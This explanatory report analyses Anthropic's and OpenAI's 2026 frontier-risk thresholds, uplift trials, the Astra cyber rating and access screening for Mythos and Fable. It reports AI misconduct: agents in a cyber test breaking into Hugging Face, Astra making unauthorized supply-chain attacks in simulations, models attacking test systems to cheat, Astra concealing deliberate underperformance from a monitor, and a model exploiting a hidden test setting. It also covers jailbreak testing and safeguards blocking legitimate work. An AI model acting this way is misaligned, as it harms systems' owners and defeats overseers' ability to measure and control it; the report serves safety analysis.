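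Far more people turned out to have unfiltered access than Anthropic had assumed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report. According to Mowshowitz, the traffic came from roughly 50,000 people working for companies that supply human feedback on models, and it skipped the filters because someone had marked it as internal. Webull reported that Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that there might be similar gaps elsewhere. The gap did not change the models' capabilities, but it increased the number of people who could have misused them.

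Written plans show little about whether a novice could do the practical work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with help from AI models available at the time or with the internet alone. The novices attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from genetic material.

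Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, and a simple approximation puts its 95 percent interval at roughly 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better with AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, but this was not quite significant either (P = 0.059). Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have made success less likely. People with AI also probably got further through the intermediate steps.

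The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within a couple of months, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. Only nine people completed the core tasks. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size would reliably detect a rise from about 7 percent to a little over 20 percent but would probably miss a doubling. The attacker in Anthropic's threshold also has up to a year, several times longer than the participants had.

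The measured benefit was smaller in the laboratory than in Anthropic's planning trial or the question-answering trial that Zhang described. The three studies used different models and participants, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the view that novices struggle because they lack practical skills that they can't easily learn from a conversation.

An expert team already has those skills, so the trial cannot show how much AI would help one. A model might help such a team far more than the novices' average suggests if it supplies one piece of specialist knowledge the team lacks, or it might add nothing the experts don't already know. Mowshowitz is not very worried by a study of 2025 models, cited in the August report, that found a 1.42-fold benefit. He worries more about models that let people do things they could not do before, and thinks a single conversation might be enough if it removes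 the one obstacle a team faces. Later models could also help more with practical problems, so a developer would need to repeat the trial with them before relying on its result.

### The estimate for skilled attackers

For novel weapons, Anthropic's August report multiplies the chances of three steps. By Mowshowitz's account, the company put the chance that a given threat actor makes an attempt at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that the attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent. It put the chance that someone then uses the weapon, on purpose or by accident, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. For one actor, the lowest and highest figures give

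0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 in 500

Anthropic treated 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate and cited other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Both are exactly ten times the figures for one actor, as they would be if there were ten such actors. With 20 actors, the same model would carry twice the risk.

Mowshowitz objects that states would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed. He also thinks the estimated chance of use is far too low, especially for accidents. The steps may not be independent either, since a government willing to pay for such a weapon is probably more willing to use it.

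The high estimate of 1 in 50 per decade implies a large expected loss, even though it is only about 0.2 percent a year. In its February report, Anthropic quotes an estimate that covid-19 reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion. A 0.2 percent chance of losing that much is an expected loss of about $28 billion a year, and Anthropic expects that a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as covid-19.

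There is little evidence yet about which skilled people would attempt an attack. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users in these cases were scientists, and Common Dreams reported that Anthropic found no concrete attempt to do harm and closed the accounts as a precaution. Their work might have been ordinary vaccine research. The cases still show that a developer watching only for novices would miss the users whose intentions are hardest to judge, because a skilled attacker's questions can look just like a legitimate scientist's.

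### Where the latest models stand

Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, had probably crossed the lower threshold, according to hugobowne's summary in *CB Threat Models*. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, Anthropic was more confident that Mythos 5 had crossed the lower threshold and placed it below the higher one, but introduced protections for both thresholds. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic's judgment also applies to Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, because the threshold depends on ability.

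The gentic.news article argues that judgments about whether a model has crossed a threshold tend towards "not crossed", because developers find it hard to measure whether a model can replace a leading specialist. It recommends intermediate warning levels. Version 2.2 addressed this problem by putting the burden of proof on the company. Under version 3.0, Anthropic explains in its Risk Reports whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. It protected Mythos 5 against both kinds of misuse anyway, so its filters depended less on that judgment.

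The answer still matters for the security of the weights. Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic for keeping even a more capable, internal-only model at ASL-3 security, which excludes state-backed attackers from the threats it must stop. Anthropic justified that exclusion in 2025 by saying it did not expect its models to meaningfully help such attackers. However, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. If Anthropic overestimates how far its best model is from the higher threshold, the programs that would gain most from stealing the model are among the attackers its security does not have to stop.

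## OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds and the Astra model

OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold depends only on what a model could do, unlike Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which depend on who would be using the model. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that a new model, Astra, was the first to reach that threshold. It began releasing Astra two days later, with restrictions.

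### The framework of April 2025

OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm. OpenAI defines this as killing or seriously injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability, and tests its major new models for it, if the risk meets five criteria:

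- plausible: someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm
- measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm
- severe: the harm would be large enough to meet the definition
- net new: the same attacker could not do the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools, such as those of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy could stop it

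In 2025 OpenAI decided that three kinds of capability met all five criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

Each risk category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by letting criminals carry out familiar cyberattacks on a much larger scale. It reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. A Critical model needs these safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because an employee, an intruder or the model itself could do damage from inside the company.

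OpenAI had not yet decided what safeguards would be strong enough for a Critical model. Until it had specified them, its rule was to "halt further development". It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

Test scores alone don't determine the rating. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and the planned safeguards, then makes a recommendation. Senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

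### Which thresholds include an attacker

| Threshold | Person assumed | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | A "novice" with basic technical training | Help create known threats, compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed |
| Biology, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Help the expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work itself when connected to equipment |
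| Cybersecurity, High | Nobody | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Nobody | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |

A hardened system is one that its owners have set up to resist attack. OpenAI doesn't explain why it assumed a novice user in biology and no user in cybersecurity. A likely reason is that a model that finds a flaw and builds the attack by itself supplies the skill, so the user's skill matters much less, while in biology someone usually has to do the laboratory work. OpenAI also dropped the human from the Critical biology threshold when a model can run the equipment itself.

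Attackers still appear elsewhere in the framework. Next to its Critical cybersecurity threshold, OpenAI warns of catastrophe from "unilateral actors" who hack military or industrial systems. It also asks its testers to get as much out of a model as the adversary they have in mind could, for example by using a version that rarely refuses.

Leaving the attacker out of a threshold makes it easier to test. In cybersecurity, testers can run the attack and see whether it works. In biology, OpenAI would need trials with novices to show that Astra helps them, but the main evidence in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from four sets of laboratory questions. Astra scored 56 percent on the 322 virology questions that Zhang described, compared with the 31 percent that OpenAI uses to represent a strong human expert. Astra passed OpenAI's marks on three of the four sets when refusals were counted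 as correct answers. OpenAI rated it High as a precaution and said that laboratory trials might change that conclusion.

OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline has the same purpose as Anthropic's 2023 one, so another developer's release would not change a model's rating. But OpenAI may still reduce its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the other developer.

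### From the first warning to the release

OpenAI had treated some models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. In July, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said Astra was not involved.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of preliminary tests and expert opinion. It tightened the protection of Astra's weights, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new rules.

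OpenAI described a broader slowdown on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, developers reward a model for successful work. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The company had also expanded the automated monitoring of its models, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity.

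OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported the same announcement as a rewrite already under way. There was also some doubt about who was applying the existing rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team behind its catastrophic risk assessments. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

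The Hugging Face intrusion and the warning about Astra came close together, so not everything OpenAI did that summer was a result of the threshold. The two-week pause followed the intrusion, as did a requirement to monitor any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, whenever it used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. The warning about Astra led OpenAI to extend that monitoring to every other use of Astra with tools, and to adopt the stricter controls on the model itself.

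OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. Four days later, it designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), writing that the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The 2025 threshold similarly refers to a "tool-augmented model". OpenAI's threshold therefore assumes that the model has generous permissions. Taking away Astra's internet access would make it less dangerous but would not change its rating.

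Astra's release began on September 3. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organizations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to approved defenders.

### The tests behind the rating

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. Irregular, an outside security company, ran two of the tests below.

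| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | Break through software similar to what OpenAI uses internally | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench, four attempts | Work out how programs function without their source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attacks with many steps | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

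Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI thinks this score may be too high because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

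The most direct evidence comes from two longer tests on widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of a task. The experts watched for safety but could not offer ideas. In one test, Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that this version lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. In the other test, Astra started from an ordinary user account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

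An attacker who wanted to repeat the browser test would need little skill but a good deal of computing. If all 64 subagents ran for the full 41 hours, they would have used

64 × 41 = 2,624 hours

of subagent time. The threshold leaves out the attacker's budget, although it would affect how many people could use the capability.

It is less clear whether Astra meets the exact wording of the threshold. OpenAI requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, and its own long tests produced two examples. Irregular found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. The results may differ because the testers allowed different amounts of time and computing. OpenAI says its tests give only a lower bound on what Astra can do, so it was reasonable to choose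 the higher rating.

Later evidence also supports the rating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate weaknesses. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both versions of Astra solved it with their cybersecurity safeguards turned off. This result is closer to the second part of OpenAI's threshold, which concerns carrying out whole attacks when given a general goal.

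### The safeguards at release

The Astra system card covers both misuse by malicious users and harmful actions that the model takes on its own. To decide what safeguards against misuse should prevent, OpenAI considered three disasters: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each one, it asked how much Astra reduced the expertise, time and money needed to cause it, both for well-resourced attackers and for smaller operations.

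OpenAI first trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In a test with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the cybersecurity requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI had created the prompts by attacking earlier models, which we should therefore expect to do badly. The 91.5 percent is more informative, since half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training.

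That score is for the model alone. In the released product, a fast classifier looks for conversations about cybersecurity or biology and passes them to a second model, which can block dangerous answers. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version that refuses more. Using automated attacks, OpenAI still found new ways to get help with exploits, and it added protections against them. Four outside companies, which could see more of the safeguards than an ordinary user can, found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

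Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these protections might also cause the system to stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

The evidence about the model's own behavior is mixed. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left them a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and an earlier OpenAI model in simulated tests. Both organizations tested what the models would attempt without safeguards to stop them, so the results probably differ because the test situations did. OpenAI's result supports the claim that Astra avoids this particular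 kind of cheating, which is narrower than the claim that it is "our most aligned model".

OpenAI added a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is going beyond what the user asked. The monitor runs alongside the model, so some harm could happen before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and lists this among the most important facts about the model.

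### What the rating could and could not decide

On August 7, OpenAI could anticipate the kind of attack but not the attacker, a position Rumsfeld had described in 2001. Only a small group could use Astra, and OpenAI had not identified anyone who planned to misuse it. If its threshold had been based on an attacker, OpenAI might have spent weeks arguing about which hackers would benefit and by how much. Instead, it tightened controls as soon as it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, more than three weeks before it was confident that the model had.

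The rating was much less useful for deciding how to release Astra. A Critical rating would be compatible with keeping Astra inside the company, offering it only to vetted defenders, or selling it to the public with some functions removed. To choose among these options, OpenAI had to consider the attackers it had left out of the threshold.

How strong the safeguards need to be also depends on who the attacker is. For biology at the High level, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need help with many steps, so it worries less about the model giving one dangerous answer. It relies on refusals, blocks and account bans to discourage the attacker over time. A skilled hacking team may need only one working exploit, and could split the work between accounts so that each request looks harmless. OpenAI lists such tactics in its cybersecurity threat model, but its public description of "well-resourced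 actors" and "smaller operations" doesn't specify their budgets, number of accounts or time, so outsiders can't tell whether refusing 91.5 percent of the test prompts is good enough. OpenAI says it left some details out of the public version because they could help attackers.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development until it specified what a Critical model required. It stopped some work on Astra but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and it could argue that work meeting those controls no longer had to stop. However, OpenAI was choosing the requirements after it knew what Astra could do and while it was preparing to release it. GAO had a similar concern about missile defense, where the agency building the system also set the standard for it.

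As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised new framework. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) released in May came before the promise and explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. On November 17, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still sorted tests into High and Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day later, describes the safeguards from research to release. OpenAI has explained a good deal about how it protected particular models, but a public standard for the next Critical model would be more useful for judging whether a future release is safe.

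A capability threshold also works only if the model does its best in the tests. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the answers that Astra got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, and it did not hide its reasoning when OpenAI merely told it about the monitor, so the result is evidence that it can hide underperformance, not that it tends to. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to underperform.

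### Risks that OpenAI cannot yet measure

A company that tracks only plausible and measurable risks will miss dangers that nobody has imagined or knows how to test for. It may also neglect a danger it has already identified. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking a model's ability to carry out long operations without human direction, because it had not worked out well enough how this would cause harm. Fifteen months later, agents broke into Hugging Face, though no human had told them to attack it.

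OpenAI had partly recognized this danger, warning in the same document that a model with hacking skills and this kind of independence might get past the company's own isolation and monitoring. It also required safeguards against misaligned models before using a model rated High in cybersecurity widely inside the company. The problem was more that OpenAI had no threshold for independence itself, so it had not promised to stop at any level of it.

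OpenAI's reason for the requirement is partly practical. It believes that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm, and it wants the worst risks to get the most attention. It also uses thresholds to tell when a model has become dangerous, which requires a test. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked risks as those for which the company has mature tests and safeguards. The events of August 2026 support this argument, because having a written threshold and tests ready to run let OpenAI act quickly on Astra.

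Some risks are hard to measure for reasons that have little to do with how serious they are. OpenAI does not track nuclear weapons risk because much of the knowledge needed to study it fully is classified. It placed this risk in a second group, Research Categories, along with independent operation, deliberate underperformance and a few others. OpenAI promises to study these risks and review them periodically, which is better than ignoring them, but Research Categories have no High or Critical levels.

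Under OpenAI's framework, if a model might be underperforming on purpose, testers should find a way around this or assume a cautious upper limit on its ability. OpenAI does something similar in its biology tests, where it counts Astra's refusals as correct answers. Making cautious assumptions could also work for other capabilities that are hard to measure, but a developer that always assumed the worst would soon have to treat every model as Critical.

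Reading what a model did during a test can also reveal things the test was not designed to measure. In one biology test, OpenAI found that early versions of a model had worked out a hidden fact about the answers from the name of a setting on the test computer. The score alone would not have shown this, and OpenAI retired the test partly because of this finding.

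## The same model released on different terms to different users

OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra did not settle who should be able to use the model. Anthropic had faced that question five months earlier with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. The company first gave the model only to selected organizations, and later released successors in two forms, Fable for the public and Mythos for approved users. Both forms use the same underlying model, so any difference in risk comes from the safeguards and the users.

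### From 50 organizations to the public

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, along with Project Glasswing, a program for using the model defensively. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and said it had no plans to release the model to the public.

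On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion selects the organizations with the most to protect, which are not necessarily the least likely to misuse the model. Anthropic also required each organization to meet its security standards.

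In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that it called robust enough. This was possible partly because the safeguards were very broad. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. If a request seems to involve cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests, but reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

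Claude Mythos 5, released to Glasswing members on the same day as Fable 5, is the same model without the cybersecurity classifiers. Anyone who got completely past Fable 5's classifiers would have Mythos 5's hacking ability. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests, although nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers. In a bug bounty, outside hackers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

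Anthropic kept the two forms when it updated the model in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The safeguards seem to make Fable only slightly less useful to other users. On one test of scientific research in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent.

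### How the developers screen users

Anthropic invited the first Glasswing members, but since October 6, 2026, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes these levels, which cover its Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

| Level | Who can apply | Work it allows | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Analyzing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit |
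| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized practice attacks, building exploits | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems, such as power grids | Authorized attacks on those systems, research into the most severe techniques | 25 |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, it must also provide evidence of its expertise, such as professional certifications or a testing accreditation, and attest that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move to this level.

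Approved users still have limits. At every level, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data, and its biology safeguards stay on. It can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its rules. The classifiers may also still block some permitted work.

OpenAI intended its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, for a broader range of users. In April 2026, the month Glasswing started, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argued against confining such models to "a very small number of approved partners". The program's access levels range from ordinary users securing their personal code to organizations that protect many others, with stricter vetting and monitoring for models that are more powerful or refuse less. OpenAI gave priority to security companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and banks, but the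 plan does not give the number admitted. By June, approved defenders could use a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

OpenAI also runs Daybreak, a cyber defense program. *Security*, OpenAI's index of its announcements, dates an expansion of Daybreak to August 10 and "Daybreak for Frontline Defenders" to September 3, the day Astra's release began. By autumn, the two companies' approaches had become quite similar, since both offered the public a filtered model and let vetted defenders apply for a less restricted one.

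### How much better Mythos was at hacking

The case for restricting Mythos depends on whether it gave attackers something they could not already get. Some skeptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 seemed about as good and its release had caused no disaster. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and reached a different conclusion about each of two skills an attacker needs. One is finding a flaw in a program, and the other is building an exploit, which is a way to use the flaw to crash the program or take control of it.

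Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models looked nearly equal in some earlier comparisons because those used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

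The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a great deal of searching at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thought Mythos's main advantages in this kind of work were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious.

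These findings make a stronger case for restricting exploit building than for restricting the search for flaws. A defender can often fix a flaw without a working exploit, while an attacker needs one. The separation is imperfect because building an exploit is also a good way to prove that a flaw is real. Anthropic's access levels roughly follow this division. Anyone can use its public models to review code, Defense Access covers confirming flaws, and exploit development requires Red Team Access.

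### The argument for giving defenders a head start

If the organizations that maintain widely used software get a powerful model first, they can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. Their fixes can also protect people who never use the model. When Linux developers fix a flaw, any hospital that runs Linux can install the update, and attackers who later get an equally good model can't use that flaw against it. An open release would give both sides the model at the same time, before the flaws are fixed.

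The benefit depends on how fast people make and install the repairs. Anthropic reported that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the slow part was now verifying, disclosing and fixing them. According to the news site CyberScoop, a joint report by three security organizations concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers with AI would move faster than defenders could patch. These findings weaken the claim that a head start of a few months helps defenders, but they are also a reason to give defenders more time.

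### Stolen accounts and insiders

Screening is a judgment about a person or an organization at the time of the application. A criminal who steals an approved user's login gets the same access, and an approved employee may later take a bribe. Even a very low rate of such failures matters when there are thousands of users. If about 200 Glasswing organizations each filled all 25 places, 5,000 people would have access. Suppose that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of an account, the same invented rate used earlier for Anthropic's own employees. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

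1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39 percent. Developers can at least close a stolen account. OpenAI compares activity with intelligence about known attackers in order to spot compromised accounts, and it can make users log in again, reduce their quotas or remove their access. Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks spread over many requests. It also requires approved organizations to replace their access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works.

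These are good replies if the developer notices the misuse in time. Some approved organizations are exempt from the 30-day rule, which leaves Anthropic with less to examine if something goes wrong. An approved attacker's work may also look like ordinary testing, since a red team's job is to break into systems. People can get around the screening too, as the contractors did when they used an exploit to reach Mythos Preview.

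### Defenders left outside

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the low end is 200,000, the roughly 200 organizations it had admitted by then were about one in a thousand of those. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the original program as limited to "a few major technology companies". A small water utility gets some protection when its suppliers fix their software, but Apple and Microsoft won't check the utility's own network.

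Both developers have responded by trying to reach small organizations indirectly. OpenAI planned to work through security vendors and other intermediaries, because many hospitals and school districts could not run such a model themselves. In August, Anthropic began putting Mythos 5 inside security products. Customers of these products receive a suggested patch or an alert but cannot give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly. It also announces $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

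This seems the most promising reply, because it changes what the customer can do with the model and so depends less on judging the customer's character. An attacker who could get someone else's code scanned would still benefit from a list of its unfixed flaws, so checking who owns the code matters as much as checking who the customer is. Anthropic limits its own scanning product to code that the customer owns.

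### Who decides whom to trust

Axios reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies now compete partly on which models they can use, so when a developer admits one company, it can hurt that company's rivals. Developers also earn money from the customers they approve, which gives them a reason to admit more people than is safe, and perhaps to favor large customers over small ones.

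The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists some of the company's grounds for refusal, including the nature of the applicant's work, whether Anthropic can confirm the applicant's identity, and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Published criteria make a refusal easier to challenge, but Anthropic still makes the decision. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large projects of this kind.

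Governments can also screen users badly. On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those on its own staff. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the technique reveal only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Nationality is also a poor guide to intent, since the order would have let an American criminal use the models but not a German hospital's security team.

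The government lifted the order on June 30. About 100 American organizations had already regained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". A defender outside the United States may pass the developer's checks and still not have access.

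### How long the advantage lasts

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download without screening, are some months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI wrote in April that advanced hacking ability would "almost certainly" become available worldwide. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards.

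Epoch's estimate is similar. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, an ordinary leading model would have caught up by about November 2026, with an interval of July 2026 to May 2027. Open-weight models would follow some months later. Cheaper models from the same developer can catch up sooner. On one test of long cyberattacks, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1. That is a good reason to tie the screening to the dangerous ability, as Anthropic did in October, and not only to Mythos.

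The developers answer that temporary protection is still useful if defenders use the time to fix software. This is reasonable, but it means a low rating based on screening should be temporary. The developer should review the rating when a comparable open-weight model appears, even if its own model and customers haven't changed.

### What screening changes in a rating

In Anterola and colleagues' formula, screening users mainly lowers the number of attempts, because fewer of the people with access want to cause harm. Fable's classifiers mainly lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. Neither changes the harm a successful attack would cause.

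An approved user who attempts an attack may even be more likely to succeed. A criminal using Fable has to get past the classifiers and then break into the target. A dishonest tester with Specialized Access has fewer safeguards to get around, and may already have passwords and detailed knowledge of the power grid they are supposed to protect. Anthropic's limit of 25 users at that level therefore makes sense, even though those users go through the strictest checks.

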